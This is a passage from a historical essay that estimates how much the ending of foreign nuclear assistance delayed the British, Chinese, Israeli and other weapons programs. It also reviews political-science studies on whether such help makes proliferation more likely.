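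Finkelstein also repeated a story he had heard from a man named Ertaud, who had run a company created for the project. Paris ordered the company to dismiss all its staff, and it did. The same day, the Israelis started another company and hired the same people to finish the job. The story is second-hand and a little too neat, but it shows why the cutoff was hard to enforce. A French engineer at Dimona could change employers and stay, unlike the Soviet specialists in China, who worked for the state and had to go home when Moscow recalled them.

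The French government could probably have stopped the companies. Finkelstein did not believe anyone could have built the reprocessing plant without official approval, and he thought de Gaulle probably knew the work was continuing. By letting the contractors finish, the government could end its own involvement without breaking contracts. The arrangement also depended on Saint-Gobain's experience at Marcoule. Goldschmidt compared the second plant to any factory that a firm builds again with a few changes. By 1960 the company no longer needed the CEA to teach it to build one.

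It is less clear what the French government shared about the bomb itself. In 1986 Perrin told the Sunday Times that France had given Israel the technology to make nuclear bombs and had worked on them with Israel (Los Angeles Times, *France Reportedly Gave Nuclear Data to Israel*, 1986). Goldschmidt said he knew of no such help and thought that de Gaulle's return had ended any military contacts. Perrin was more senior and may have known more, but he was 85 and gave no details in the published summary. If he was right, France had shared some of the most sensitive knowledge before it cut back any aid.

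### Losing French uranium and buying it from Argentina

Supplying the uranium gave France leverage over the reactor even after it had stepped back from the reprocessing plant. In December 1960 Couve de Murville told the US Secretary of State, Christian Herter, that France would supply Dimona's raw materials and receive any plutonium it produced. If Israel used only French fuel and handed over the plutonium as promised, it could not get material for a weapon from the reactor.

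But in June 1964 Jean-Marie Soutou, a senior French diplomat, said the agreement was "loosely drafted" and did not forbid Israel to use uranium from elsewhere, although the French thought this would violate its spirit. The National Security Archive's *The Israel-Argentina Yellowcake Connection* (2013) includes a British report of his remarks.

Israel had begun looking for other uranium suppliers before France stopped deliveries. In 1960 Argentina authorised the sale of 6 tons of yellowcake, a uranium concentrate, to two German firms, and an Argentine official later acknowledged that it had gone to Israel. In 1962 Argentina sold Israel 10 tons directly and announced the sale, although Israel had asked for secrecy. Israel also tried to buy uranium in Gabon, a former French colony, but France blocked the sale by buying the uranium first.

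The French foreign ministry apparently cut off Israel's uranium in the spring of 1963. One of its experts, Jacques Martin, told American diplomats that Israel had refused to promise to buy only from France. In January 1964 he predicted that the reactor could run for only a few more weeks without new fuel. Goldschmidt instead recalled that France ended its uranium dealings around 1964, after learning that Israel was secretly trying to buy elsewhere. The American cables were written much closer to the events, so 1963 is the better date. But Goldschmidt may have been right about the reason, since by May 1963 a French diplomat had told the CIA about Israel's attempt to buy uranium in Gabon.

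Goldschmidt also admitted that France had received 20 tons of Israel's uranium and never returned it. "We didn't behave very well with them," he said.

Israel replaced the French supply with a much larger Argentine purchase. In March 1964 Jacob Koop, a Canadian intelligence analyst, estimated that Israel would need 16 to 20 tons of uranium a year to produce plutonium steadily. That spring Canadian intelligence learned that Argentina had agreed to sell Israel 80 to 100 tons over 33 months, enough for at least four years by Koop's estimate. A British official wrote that Israel now had "virtually unlimited supplies of uranium free of safeguards". Safeguards are outside inspections to check how a country uses nuclear material.

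American and British officials were sceptical about the reported sale of Argentine uranium to Israel until the US embassy in Buenos Aires investigated. The State Department's request for information, *Israeli Purchase of Argentine Uranium* (1964), mentioned an unconfirmed report that the two countries had made the agreement on 3 November 1963. The embassy's reply, also titled *Israeli Purchase of Argentine Uranium* (1964), confirmed a sale of 100 tons over three years but gave a starting date of 1 January 1963. Israel was to use the uranium only for peaceful purposes, but Argentina had arranged no inspections to verify this. The Argentines told Washington that they could apply strong safeguards only to future sales. When American scientists asked about the uranium at Dimona in 1966, their hosts said it was a question for "higher officials".

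France therefore lost its leverage over Dimona partly because it used that leverage. It had a claim to the plutonium while it supplied the fuel, but no claim to plutonium that Israel produced with Argentine uranium. A British defence intelligence official doubted in 1964 that withdrawing the remaining French help would do more than delay the program.

### When the complex was finished

Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, a policy The Times of Israel's *When Argentina sold uranium oxide to Israel* calls nuclear ambiguity. It has therefore never given a date for its first weapon, so the completion of its program can only mean that of the reactor and the reprocessing plant. Only the reactor's completion date is fairly firm.

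American analysts concluded in a special intelligence estimate of 8 December 1960 that producing plutonium for weapons was "at least one major purpose" of the complex. They expected Israel to have some weapons-grade plutonium in 1963 or 1964, and possibly as early as 1962. Two weeks later, Ben-Gurion told the Israeli parliament that the reactor was exclusively for peaceful purposes. In January 1963, according to the National Security Archive (2019), American analysts expected the reactor to start operating later that year. By early January 1964, the US government had learned that the reactor had just gone critical, meaning that it could sustain a chain reaction.

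The reactor started up around the end of 1963, though it may have reached full power much later. One early report suggests that the startup was behind schedule. In the summer of 1960, an Israeli oil executive told an American businessman about the project, and the American understood that it would be finished in about two years. But the American also wrongly described it as a gas-cooled power station, so his forecast is weak evidence that the French cutoff caused a delay.

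The Americans had much more trouble determining whether Dimona would have a reprocessing plant. According to Burr and Cohen, a second American report from December 1960, by the Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee, is the only known US intelligence report to state unequivocally that Dimona would include such a plant and was related to weapons. Later analysts treated the question as open until the late 1960s. Israeli officials added to the confusion by saying in 1961 that they planned a plant, in 1962 that they did not, and in 1964 that they had postponed a small pilot version. Meanwhile, Israel kept the large underground plant in the French design secret.

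Western estimates of Israel's reprocessing capability conflicted even within the same year. In April 1964 a British official wrote that Israel already had reprocessing facilities, citing unspecified recent intelligence. In October an American estimate described the lack of a plant as a "major deficiency" in any weapons program. American scientists visited Dimona once a year from 1964 to 1969, but their visits did not settle whether Israel could reprocess fuel.

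In February 1967 several Israeli sources told the US embassy that Israel "either has or is about to complete" the reprocessing plant and was six to eight weeks from a bomb. State Department analysts could neither prove nor disprove this but found some of the claims plausible. The timing fits Bunk's account that Israel assembled its first devices just before the war that June. If that account is right, the plant was probably working by the spring of 1967, unless Israel got plutonium elsewhere. The plant can't have had much fuel from Dimona to process before 1964.

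The possible completion dates for the plant span about three years. Outsiders also cannot tell how long de Gaulle's decision delayed it, because they do not know when Saint-Gobain had originally promised to finish. Finkelstein, who had never seen the contract, said in 1993 that it was still highly classified.

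## How long the cutoffs delayed the British and Chinese bombs

Britain tested its first bomb about five years and nine months after its ministers decided to build one, and China tested its first about four years and two months after the last Soviet nuclear specialists left. The cutoffs can explain only part of these intervals, because both countries still had plants to finish when the help stopped and would have needed some of that time even if it had continued.

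The British interval also starts from a domestic decision rather than from the cutoff, but this makes little difference because, according to an opinion article in the UK Defence Journal, the McMahon Act took effect on 1 January 1947, a week before the ministers met.

### What American help would have saved Britain

The Act mainly denied Britain access to American experience of building and running large plants. Britain tested its bomb less than a year after its reprocessing plant started work, so the plutonium supply probably determined the date. If so, any delay in the plants delayed the bomb by the same amount.

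The closest thing to a contemporary estimate comes from Roger Makins, who told Dean Acheson in early 1947 that the 12 to 14 obstacles on his list might delay particular operations by six months or more. The delays must have overlapped, because twelve in a row would have taken six years, longer than the whole program took from decision to test. If they ran in parallel and the worst of them delayed Britain's plutonium, Britain lost about six months. That is a reasonable lower estimate, but a shaky one. Most of the obstacles had come up at the Canadian reactor site, and Britain built a different kind of reactor. But Makins wanted his request to look modest, so he may have understated the trouble.

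An upper estimate of the delay comes from assuming that full American help would have let Britain work as fast as the quickest programs of the time. The Manhattan Project took a little under four years and the Soviet project took four. At that pace, a program that began in January 1947 would have tested around the end of 1950, so the Act would have delayed Britain by a little under two years. Counting from May 1946, when work on the research centre at Harwell was already under way, raises the delay to about two and a half years. Britain could hardly have worked much faster than that, since it had a small fraction of the American or Soviet resources, although its designers already knew how the plutonium bomb worked.

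Margaret Gowing, the official historian of the British project, is quoted on the UK government's history blog as judging that Britain had to make a bomb itself if it wanted to be sure of an atomic deterrent. That judgment concerns motive, not delay. According to the blog, a weapon was five years off when the ministers met. That figure is for the program Britain actually had, without American plant data, so it does not show when Britain would have had a bomb with American help.

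Postwar shortages would have slowed the British program even if the Americans had shared everything. Brown describes an economic collapse after the United States abruptly ended Lend-Lease, its wartime supply program, while Britain's garrisons abroad went on absorbing men and materials. The project still received money, costing about 11 percent of the Ministry of Supply's budget between 1946 and 1952, according to the UK Defence Journal article. American drawings would have saved engineers' time, but Britain would still have had to find the steel and the builders. It took three years and nine months to get from the decision to the start-up of the first plutonium-producing reactor at Windscale. Some of the delay attributed to the Act in the upper estimate was therefore due to the shortages. A delay of about a year seems the most likely, though the evidence does not rule out six months or two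 years.

### The 1949 talks on pooled production

This assumes that, with full help, Britain would have built the same bomb sooner. But in 1949 the two governments discussed arrangements under which Britain might not have built one for years, or at all.

That July, most members of the US Atomic Energy Commission favoured granting a British request for information on producing bombs, according to a New York Times report carried by a New Zealand paper (*Atomic Bomb Secrets*, Papers Past). Talks between the United States, Britain and Canada opened in Washington on 20 September. In November, Attlee told the Commons that the talks had made good progress and would resume on the 28th (Hansard, 1949).

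On 2 December the Commission's general manager, Carroll Wilson, set out the American view in remarks that Arneson then sent to his British counterpart. The British had suggested having nearly all the plants needed to turn ore into weapons in Britain, even if they made only a few weapons. Wilson objected that this would occupy Britain's best people for several years and do little to improve weapons. The United States had learned a great deal since the war and had built large plants that could quickly turn new ideas into stockpiled weapons. He wanted leading British and Canadian scientists to join the American program, and accepted that this would "necessarily curtail the weapons effort" planned in Britain. Arneson stressed that these were not formal proposals.

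Press reports went further. In mid-December, the Wanganui Chronicle's *Partnership In Atomic Weapons* (1949), a United Press story, reported that Britain and Canada were willing to give up making bombs if the Americans relaxed their secrecy. TIME's *Atomic Age Bombs for Britain* described a British proposal that the United States make bombs for all three countries for at least three years, with some stored in Britain. Britain would suspend production but continue research. Much later, the Independent, citing an unpublished official document, reported that General Dwight Eisenhower had offered Britain the bomb in 1949 to persuade it to drop its own program, and that Britain refused.

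These accounts conflict on what each side wanted. Britain may have changed its position as the talks went on, or reporters may have mixed up American ideas with British ones. Arneson's record, which deserves the most weight, shows the Americans pressing for a smaller British program while the British were still asking for a complete one.

If the three governments had agreed in early 1950 on something like the plan in TIME, Britain would have made no bombs until at least 1953. It actually tested one in October 1952, so by that comparison the failure to restore cooperation brought the British-made bomb forward. But under the plan Britain would also have had American-made bombs on its soil, perhaps sooner than it had any of its own, so the failure may have delayed British access to a bomb.

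It is hard to say whether any British government would have accepted the bargain. Attlee and Bevin had wanted an independent bomb since 1947. But when Churchill returned to office in 1951, he thought Britain "should have the art rather than the article", according to Brown, and Lord Cherwell had to talk him out of it. Brown thinks a joint program was unlikely even before the exposure of Klaus Fuchs in February 1950 ruled it out. A full partnership from 1945 might have made a separate program seem less necessary, but that is a guess about what ministers would have wanted.

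### China's target dates and actual dates

The supplementary agreement of September 1958, which predated the break, called for the Soviet-assisted projects in China to be completed in 1959 or 1960. If those dates are taken literally, the Lanzhou enrichment plant was at least three years late, since it produced its first highly enriched uranium in January 1964. The plutonium plants, which began producing in 1966, were more than five years late.

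The schedule was too optimistic to take literally. According to the Soviet letter of June 1959, fissile material would not be available until mid-1961 at the earliest. By September 1960, only nine of the 30 projects were complete, with designs finished or nearly finished for 16 and equipment deliveries for 13, according to Shen and Xia. However, Moscow caused some of this delay by slowing its deliveries of equipment and technical materials in the months before the recall.

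Some of Moscow's broken promises did not delay the Chinese bomb. Moscow withheld the uranium hexafluoride needed to start up the Lanzhou plant, but Chinese workshops were making it a year before trials at the plant began. Moscow's refusal to supply the model bomb probably caused no delay by itself. Chinese designers began studying the science of the bomb in early 1960, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), and by the end of 1962 their work was well ahead of uranium production. The plutonium plants were delayed the most, but China had chosen to suspend them and did not need plutonium for its first test.

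China's first test had to wait for the Lanzhou plant, so the delay depends on how much sooner the plant would have worked with Soviet help. The upper estimate starts from the earliest date in the Soviet letter, mid-1961, and adds the nine months that China actually took to get from its first highly enriched uranium to a test. That puts the test in spring 1962, about two and a half years earlier than it happened. In January 1960, before the recall, a CIA bulletin (CIA 1960) summarised an American magazine article predicting a Chinese test in late 1961 or early 1962. This is weak support for the estimate because the article relied on unnamed intelligence sources in Hong Kong.

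This estimate also assumes that the designers would have been ready by 1962, but without the model bomb and its blueprints they probably would not have been. If Moscow had still refused the model but left its engineers at Lanzhou, the uranium might have arrived in 1961 or 1962, and the designers would then have held up the test. Adding the same nine months to the end of 1962 gives a test in the autumn of 1963, about a year earlier than the real one. The designers might have worked faster if they had known the uranium was coming, so a year is a reasonable lower estimate of the delay.

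American intelligence correctly predicted that the program would survive, but it is a poor guide to how long the delay was. The U.S. State Department's *Chinese Communist Advanced Weapons Capabilities* (1962), an April intelligence estimate, judged that even a complete halt in Soviet help would have caused "delays rather than their abandonment", but did not estimate how long the delays would be. Its analysts expected China to use plutonium first and thought Lanzhou probably could not produce weapon-grade uranium before 1965. After new photography, the U.S. State Department's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1963) conceded that China had begun a more ambitious program with Soviet help than analysts had thought. The revised estimate, as the Nautilus Institute quotes it, expected enough fissile material for a test in "early 1964", which was nearly right. Yet in another estimate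 published by the State Department, analysts who had just identified the test site at Lop Nor doubted that China would have enough material in the next few months. China tested in October 1964.

### Famine and retrenchment in China

The Soviet specialists left during the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, so dates alone are not enough to separate the effects of the recall from those of the famine. If the famine slowed work at Lanzhou, it would have done so even if the Soviets had stayed, and the recall caused less of the delay than the estimates above suggest.

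Some evidence suggests that China's economic troubles reached the armed forces. The 1962 estimate drew on Chinese army documents captured in Tibet, which recorded severe food shortages in the winter of 1960 to 1961 and sharp cuts in the materials allocated to the military. Photographs from February 1962 showed that work had stopped on a hydroelectric station near Lanzhou that China had hoped to open in 1960. The analysts took this as a sign that the enrichment plant had no power supply. But according to China's official history, trials at the plant had started two months earlier, so it must have had electricity from somewhere else. The stalled station is therefore better evidence of China's economic troubles than of a delay to the bomb.

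*Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* says that members of the program were starving, but that political support helped it get through the "three hard years" better than other programs. The American analysts also guessed that China would protect a few very high-priority projects. This complicates the essay's argument that China did not depend on Soviet help. If the leadership sheltered the bomb program from the famine, the famine explains less of Lanzhou's lateness, and the loss of Soviet help or an unrealistic schedule must explain more.

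The recall and the slowdown before it probably delayed the Chinese test by one to two and a half years. If the famine seriously slowed work at Lanzhou, the delay was closer to one year.

### Whether a cutoff can speed a program up

After the 1952 test, the British nuclear engineer Leonard Owen said that the McMahon Act was probably one of the best things that had happened, because it "made us work and think for ourselves along independent lines". The UK Defence Journal article that quotes him gives no original source. Owen was praising independence rather than speed, and he already knew that the bomb had worked.

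A later comparison of weapon designs gives some support to Owen's view of the quality of British work. In August 1958 the Americans disclosed nine designs and the British seven, and the same article says that some of the British designs impressed the Americans. But this does not show that Britain would have tested later than 1952 if it had kept American help.

Showing that would require evidence that ministers gave the project money or priority because of the Act and would otherwise have waited. The evidence is mixed. British officials were planning for plutonium in September 1945, and when Churchill told Parliament that November that he took a British bomb as already agreed, nobody challenged him, according to the UK government's blog. This suggests that Britain would have built a bomb without the Act. But the formal decision came five months after the Act, and Brown links it to both the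 Act and the failure of talks on international control. The 1949 plan for pooled production remains the best reason to think that Britain might have got its bomb later under a complete partnership.

In the Chinese version of the claim, Soviet betrayal forced China to rely on itself. After the Soviet Union refused to provide the model bomb, the nuclear ministry cut back some programs to concentrate on the most urgent problems. It also set new targets: a breakthrough in three years, mastery of the technology in five and bombs in stock in eight, which meant 1967. Shen and Xia think the loss of Soviet help may even have strengthened Mao's determination. China tested its first bomb about three years before the 1967 target.

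The planners may have been cautious when they set the target during the crisis, so beating it does not show that the crisis helped. The policy of self-reliance was also older than the break. In October 1956 Marshal Nie Rongzhen told colleagues that China would pursue missile research with or without Soviet aid. The extra design work could not have brought the test forward either, because the designers finished before the uranium was ready.

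Chinese planning papers from before June 1959 that put the first test after 1964 would support the claim that the break sped up the Chinese bomb. So would records showing that the government sent Lanzhou people or equipment after the break that it would not have sent otherwise, and that these saved more time than China lost when the Soviet installers left. Mao's remark in June 1958 that ten years would be enough, which would mean 1968, is not a schedule for the first test, because he was also talking about hydrogen bombs and intercontinental missiles. Ichikawa (2019), in *Reconsidering "Eternal Brotherhood"*, traces the story of China's "single-handed efforts" to an authorised Chinese history, which blamed inadequate Soviet support. If that support was poor, losing it cannot have delayed China much, but that does not show that losing it saved time.

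The table lists the judgments of participants, scholars and analysts first, then the estimates worked out from dates.

| Who made it | Program | Estimate | How firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roger Makins, 1947 | Britain | Six months or more on particular operations | Weak: a negotiator's figure, and not for the whole bomb |
| Leonard Owen, after 1952 | Britain | The Act did good; no figure | Weak: hindsight, and about independence rather than speed |
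| Shen and Xia | China | May have slowed progress "considerably"; no figure | Fairly firm that there was a delay |
| Liu and Liu, as *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* reports them | China | Still on course for a test in 1964 or 1965 after the Soviets left | Fits what happened, but gives no date with continued help |
| U.S. State Department, 1962 | China | Delay without abandonment; no figure | Right about survival, wrong about Lanzhou |
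| Arithmetic from dates | Britain | Six months to two years, probably about one; two and a half at the extreme | Rough: depends on the start date and on shortages |
| Arithmetic from dates | Britain, with production pooled from 1950 | No British-made bomb before 1953, so no delay | Speculative: rests on a press report of a plan nobody adopted |
| Arithmetic from dates | China | One to two and a half years | Rough: the famine could lower it |

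## Other broken nuclear partnerships, including those that ended without a bomb

Britain, France, China and Israel all got the bomb, so their cases cannot show how often a cutoff stops a program.

Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, counts 17 countries that pursued nuclear weapons after 1954. Seven got them: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and South Africa. The other ten did not: Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Libya, South Korea, Syria and Taiwan. Some of these ten are doubtful cases. Scholars disagree about whether Argentina ever wanted a bomb, and American intelligence concluded in 1966 that neither Australia nor Egypt was seeking one. Leaving out all three raises the success rate from about two in five to one in two.

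These rates do not measure the effect of losing a partner, because some of the failed programs never had one. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) reports that Egypt asked the Soviet Union and then China for help with sensitive technology, and that both refused. India, Pakistan, South Korea, Taiwan and Libya are better tests, because each had a foreign supplier that withdrew or that another government forced out.

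### India and Pakistan

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor based closely on NRX, the Montreal Laboratory's heavy-water reactor. Canada had supplied CIRUS, and the United States had provided heavy water for it. India had promised both countries to use their help only for peaceful purposes, and it called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion.

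Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days of India's first test and formally ended it in 1976. By then India had the reactor, Indian-made fuel, its own reprocessing plant and chemists who had run it. The cutoff mainly hurt India's electricity program, because Canada left a second power reactor in Rajasthan unfinished. Indian engineers completed it years late and then built more of the same type. The United States also imposed sanctions on India in the late 1970s, but Miller notes that it waived them when other foreign-policy aims came first. India did not test again until 1998, and politics explains that gap better than any lack of skill.

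Canada's reaction had more effect on countries that had not tested a nuclear device. Canada and the United States threatened to withhold nuclear trade from governments that had not ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Italy, Japan and South Korea all ratified it within about two years of the Indian test.

In 1974 Pakistan hired SGN, a French engineering firm, to design a reprocessing plant at Chashma, in Punjab. The United States objected, as it did to similar sales to Brazil, Iran, South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s. France withdrew in 1978, before Pakistan had any fissile material, but SGN had already handed over much of the design.

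France's withdrawal may not have delayed Pakistan's bomb. To get plutonium from the French drawings, Pakistan still had to build the plant and find fuel to reprocess. Its only power reactor, supplied by Canada, was under international inspection, and the French plant would have been too. Even if France had stayed, Pakistan might not have obtained plutonium for weapons soon.

Pakistan was already working on uranium. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had worked in the Netherlands for a contractor of the European enrichment company Urenco, had stolen plans for a gas centrifuge, a machine that separates uranium isotopes by spinning gas at high speed. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, argues that the plans slowed Pakistan down. Urenco had already abandoned the design, and the drawings were incomplete, inaccurate and did not explain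 why the designers had chosen particular materials and tolerances. To use them, Pakistan dropped its work on a simpler machine. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, estimates that Pakistan needed six years to complete its centrifuge design, while countries that developed simple centrifuges on their own took two years on average.

Pakistan then found a new partner in China. Kroenig writes that from 1981 to 1986 China gave it highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a weapon design. Chinese technicians stayed until the enrichment plant was fully working, so Pakistan had help from people who had already solved the same problems. Pakistan probably assembled its first weapon in 1990, and it conducted nuclear tests in 1998.

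Pakistan's determination kept the program going after France withdrew, but Chinese material and advice strongly influenced when it succeeded. Britain after 1946 and China after 1960 did not find another state to replace the partner they had lost, so their successes are stronger evidence than Pakistan's that a country can finish a bomb on its own.

### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea began a weapons program in the early 1970s, when President Park Chung-hee doubted that American troops would stay to defend the country. In 1975 it ordered a reprocessing plant from SGN, which was also working for Pakistan, but cancelled the order early the next year under American pressure. SGN had delivered so little that Kroenig lists South Korea among the countries that received no sensitive help.

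The pressure worked because South Korea depended on its allies for much more than the reprocessing plant. It was building nuclear power stations to reduce oil imports and relied on American equipment and fuel. Miller describes how Washington threatened to end this trade, along with its security commitments and foreign aid, while Canada threatened to withhold power reactors unless Seoul gave up reprocessing. South Korea ended its weapons program in the late 1970s.

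It is hard to know whether South Korea could have built the plant by itself, because it never made a serious attempt. But in 2004 the government admitted that South Korean scientists had secretly separated a tiny amount of plutonium in 1982 and enriched a little uranium in 2000. Those experiments were far too small for a weapon, but they suggest that something other than a lack of know-how kept South Korea from continuing.

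Taiwan had received more help. Canada supplied its research reactor, which was the same type that made the plutonium for India's test, and Kroenig's data list French help with reprocessing from 1975. India and Taiwan therefore had similar reactors and some foreign training in using them, but only India built a bomb.

Dependence on the United States explains much of the difference. Taiwan imported more than 80 percent of its energy, mostly as oil, and was building nuclear power stations that ran on American fuel. In 1977 Taiwanese officials met to discuss American demands about their nuclear program. Most said Taiwan had to accept the demands, because nuclear plants would soon produce half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Miller dates the end of the program to the late 1970s.

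But Taiwan resumed the work in secret. In 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at its nuclear research institute, defected to the United States with evidence of the work, and Washington made Taiwan shut down the research reactor. The United States had to intervene again because its first intervention had changed Taiwan's policy but left the island's scientists, reactor and reasons for wanting a bomb in place. In *Nuclear U-Turns*, Hersman and Peters (2006) wrote that the nuclear ambitions of South Korea and Taiwan had been dormant for more than two decades, but still asked what could lead either to start again.

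Miller concedes that South Korea and Taiwan are easy cases for his argument, because friends of the United States are more likely to give in to Washington. Sweden, which was friendly but not an ally, behaved similarly without any open rupture. In the late 1940s its planners wanted a nuclear energy program that could also supply plutonium for weapons. By the early 1960s its reactors used American heavy water, and using them for a bomb would have violated the spirit of its agreement with the United States. Reactors that ran on American enriched uranium came with inspections, and they were becoming the cheaper choice, partly because the United States kept fuel prices low. Other considerations helped turn Sweden against a bomb, but by then a weapons program would also have put its electricity plans at risk.

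A threat to withdraw help may also prevent programs from starting, which leaves even less for historians to study. Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) finds that since the late 1970s, American sanctions have deterred countries from starting weapons programs but have not stopped those already under way. He argues that people underrate sanctions because they look at the governments that ignored the threat. The same reasoning applies to cutoffs, because a government that gives up in advance, expecting to lose its partner, never becomes a case of a broken partnership.

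### Libya

Libya had oil money and spent thirty years trying to buy nuclear technology it could not make. NTI's *Libya Nuclear Overview* records that in 1973 Libya tried to buy 20 calutrons, machines that use magnets to enrich uranium, from the French company Thomson-CSF. The company's leaders apparently supported the sale, but the French government blocked it. In the 1980s a foreign expert began a research and design program at Tajoura, near Tripoli.

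Libya's best chance at a bomb came from Khan, who by then was selling Pakistan's centrifuge technology abroad. Kroenig dates the first Pakistani help to 1997 and lists enrichment technology and a weapon design as part of the aid. Braun and Chyba describe Khan's network as part of a trade in which developing countries with different technical abilities helped one another's weapons programs.

Libya never made a working enrichment plant out of these purchases. Montgomery attributes this partly to what Khan sold, which included used and broken parts for a poor centrifuge but no quality control or practical experience of running it. Khan said that the Libyans and Iranians "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how". He had an interest in making his customers look incapable of building a bomb, but Libya's failure supports what he said about Libya. In an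 MIT News *3 Questions* interview, Kemp blames Libya's political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions, and says that technical barriers can make such weaknesses worse.

Montgomery raises the possibility that Libya's leaders may also have cared less about the bomb than about what they could get for giving up the program. This is difficult to rule out, because Libya did trade the program for better relations with the West. American and British intelligence had known since 2000 that Khan was shipping equipment there. In 2003 they intercepted the ship *BBC China* after tracking its cargo of centrifuge parts from the factory. On 19 December that year, in a joint statement with Britain and the United States, Libya renounced its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and agreed to inspections (Hart and Kile, *Libya's renunciation of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and ballistic missiles*).

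Libya lost its supplier, Khan's network, just as it gave up its program, so that loss cannot explain why the program had achieved so little. Lack of know-how and weak organisation had already held it back. The interception may have prevented later progress by keeping the remaining parts out. Libya is also a rare case in which outsiders recovered most of what a program had received. In January 2004 American aircraft carried the weapon drawings and key centrifuge parts out of the country, with the Libyan government's consent.

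### Sensitive help and the odds of getting a bomb

The five countries are too few and too different to yield a success rate. Political scientists have tried to find one by comparing all countries over several decades.

Kroenig studied 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. He counts a country as having received sensitive help if another state ever helped it design or build nuclear weapons, gave it a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or helped it build an enrichment or reprocessing plant that could make such material. Ordinary reactors, scientific exchanges and missiles do not count. His 12 recipients include Japan, Brazil, Algeria, China, Israel, Pakistan, Taiwan and Libya.

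His model estimates the risk that a country will acquire nuclear weapons in a given year, allowing for its wealth, industry, rivals, allies and political system. Sensitive help increased that risk by 711 percent, or about eightfold. Among the 18 countries that already had a weapons program, the increase was 338 percent. A test comparing recipients with similar countries that had received no such help suggested an increase of more than 1,200 percent. A large industrial base had a bigger effect than sensitive help, raising the risk roughly thirtyfold.

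The percentages are less precise than they look, because they depend on very few events. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in the period, and only China, Israel and Pakistan had received sensitive help. Kroenig reports that his result holds if he drops any one of these three, but is no longer statistically significant if he drops any two. Sensitive help seems to make a bomb much more likely, but nine of his 12 recipients had none by 2000. One of the nine, North Korea, tested a bomb in 2006.

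The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain, because suppliers do not choose recipients at random and a government that has decided to build a bomb will look harder for help. Kroenig's controls for rivalry and industry address part of this problem, but they do not fully account for how badly a government wanted the bomb, which seems to have mattered a great deal in Pakistan and perhaps in Libya.

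Kroenig's coding is poorly suited to measuring the effect of cutoffs because it records only whether a country *ever* received help. A partnership that ended early counts the same as one that ran to completion. He counts China as a recipient from 1958 onward, although the Soviet specialists left in 1960. He describes seven full years of French assistance to Israel without allowing for the cutback of 1960. His data also leave out knowledge that people carried home. He does not count Britain, whose scientists worked at Los Alamos, or France as a recipient.

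This weakness also partly answers the selection objection. All three successful recipients in Kroenig's data had lost some or all of a supplier's help, so even the countries that relied most on foreign plants and designs could lose a supplier and still succeed. This does not show that ruptures are harmless, because Kroenig's study does not compare recipients that kept their partners with similar ones that lost them.

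Montgomery is more sceptical about how much the help achieves. He notes that suppliers made at least 14 sensitive transfers between 1958 and 2002, few of which worked well. He argues that the governments most eager for foreign help are often the least able to use it. He thinks even North Korea, an apparent exception, supports his case. It chose Khan's better centrifuge design and learned to make the parts itself, but its first test, in 2006, used plutonium, so the centrifuges did not bring that test forward.

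Montgomery's argument fits Libya better than it fits China in the 1950s, because China had Soviet engineers on site while Libya bought parts from a smuggler. Kroenig puts both cases in one category in his data. The two scholars would probably disagree much less if they separated help that included experienced people from shipments of equipment alone.

### Civilian help

Political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann calls getting fissile material the hardest step toward a bomb, but he thinks the danger begins well before a country gets a reprocessing plant. His *Spreading Temptation* (2009) found that even training nuclear scientists or supplying research and power reactors made recipient countries more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually to get them. The study covered more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000.

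According to a post for the Council on Foreign Relations, Iran secretly experimented with reprocessing from 1988 to 1992, using fuel it had irradiated in the Tehran Research Reactor. The United States had supplied that reactor in the 1960s, when the Shah was its ally. The revolution ended the partnership about a decade before the experiments, but Washington had no way to retrieve the reactor.

Kroenig found the opposite for reactors. In every model, countries that had ever received help with a research or power reactor were less likely to acquire nuclear weapons, though the effect was not always statistically significant. He suggested that the Non-Proliferation Treaty might be working as intended, with countries giving up the bomb in return for peaceful technology. He was one of four scholars who replied to Fuhrmann in *Correspondence* (2010).

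Miller objects that Fuhrmann counts agreements instead of reactors. More than twenty countries signed an agreement related to nuclear power but never began building a power station. Miller looked at countries that had a power reactor running or under construction between 1954 and 2000. In an average year, 0.51 percent of them started a weapons program, compared with 0.20 percent of other countries. Most of this difference disappeared once he allowed for wealth and industry. The remaining 40 percent increase in the odds was not statistically significant and was small compared with the sevenfold effect of industrial capacity. Reactors also did little to help programs succeed. Four of the nine countries that pursued the bomb alongside an energy program got it, and so did three of the eight that pursued it without one.

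Miller grants that reactors teach useful skills but thinks the political drawbacks of having them roughly cancel the benefits. American intelligence agencies underestimated weapons programs in 15 percent of their assessments of countries with power reactors and 52 percent of their assessments of countries without them. Countries with energy programs faced American sanctions in 29 percent of the years in which they were pursuing a bomb, compared with 9 percent for countries without such programs. A country that buys its reactor fuel abroad also has more to lose from sanctions.

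His figures are somewhat fragile too. He acknowledges that the statistics could miss a moderate effect because new weapons programs are so rare. Changing how he classifies North Korea also raises the success rate for countries with an energy program to 50 percent and lowers the rate for those without one to 29 percent. But his explanation accounts for cases that Fuhrmann's finding doesn't explain. Civilian cooperation gave South Korea and Taiwan skills, but also a supplier that could damage their economies. India had less to fear from Canada because it could fuel its own reactors.

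### Developing centrifuges without a partner

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly all states can now make the basic gas centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or controlled imports. He studied 21 centrifuge programs and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that he found 14 countries had obtained centrifuges with very modest technical and human resources. He thinks technology stopped being a barrier in the 1970s and 1980s, because ordinary engineering had improved while the requirements stayed the same.

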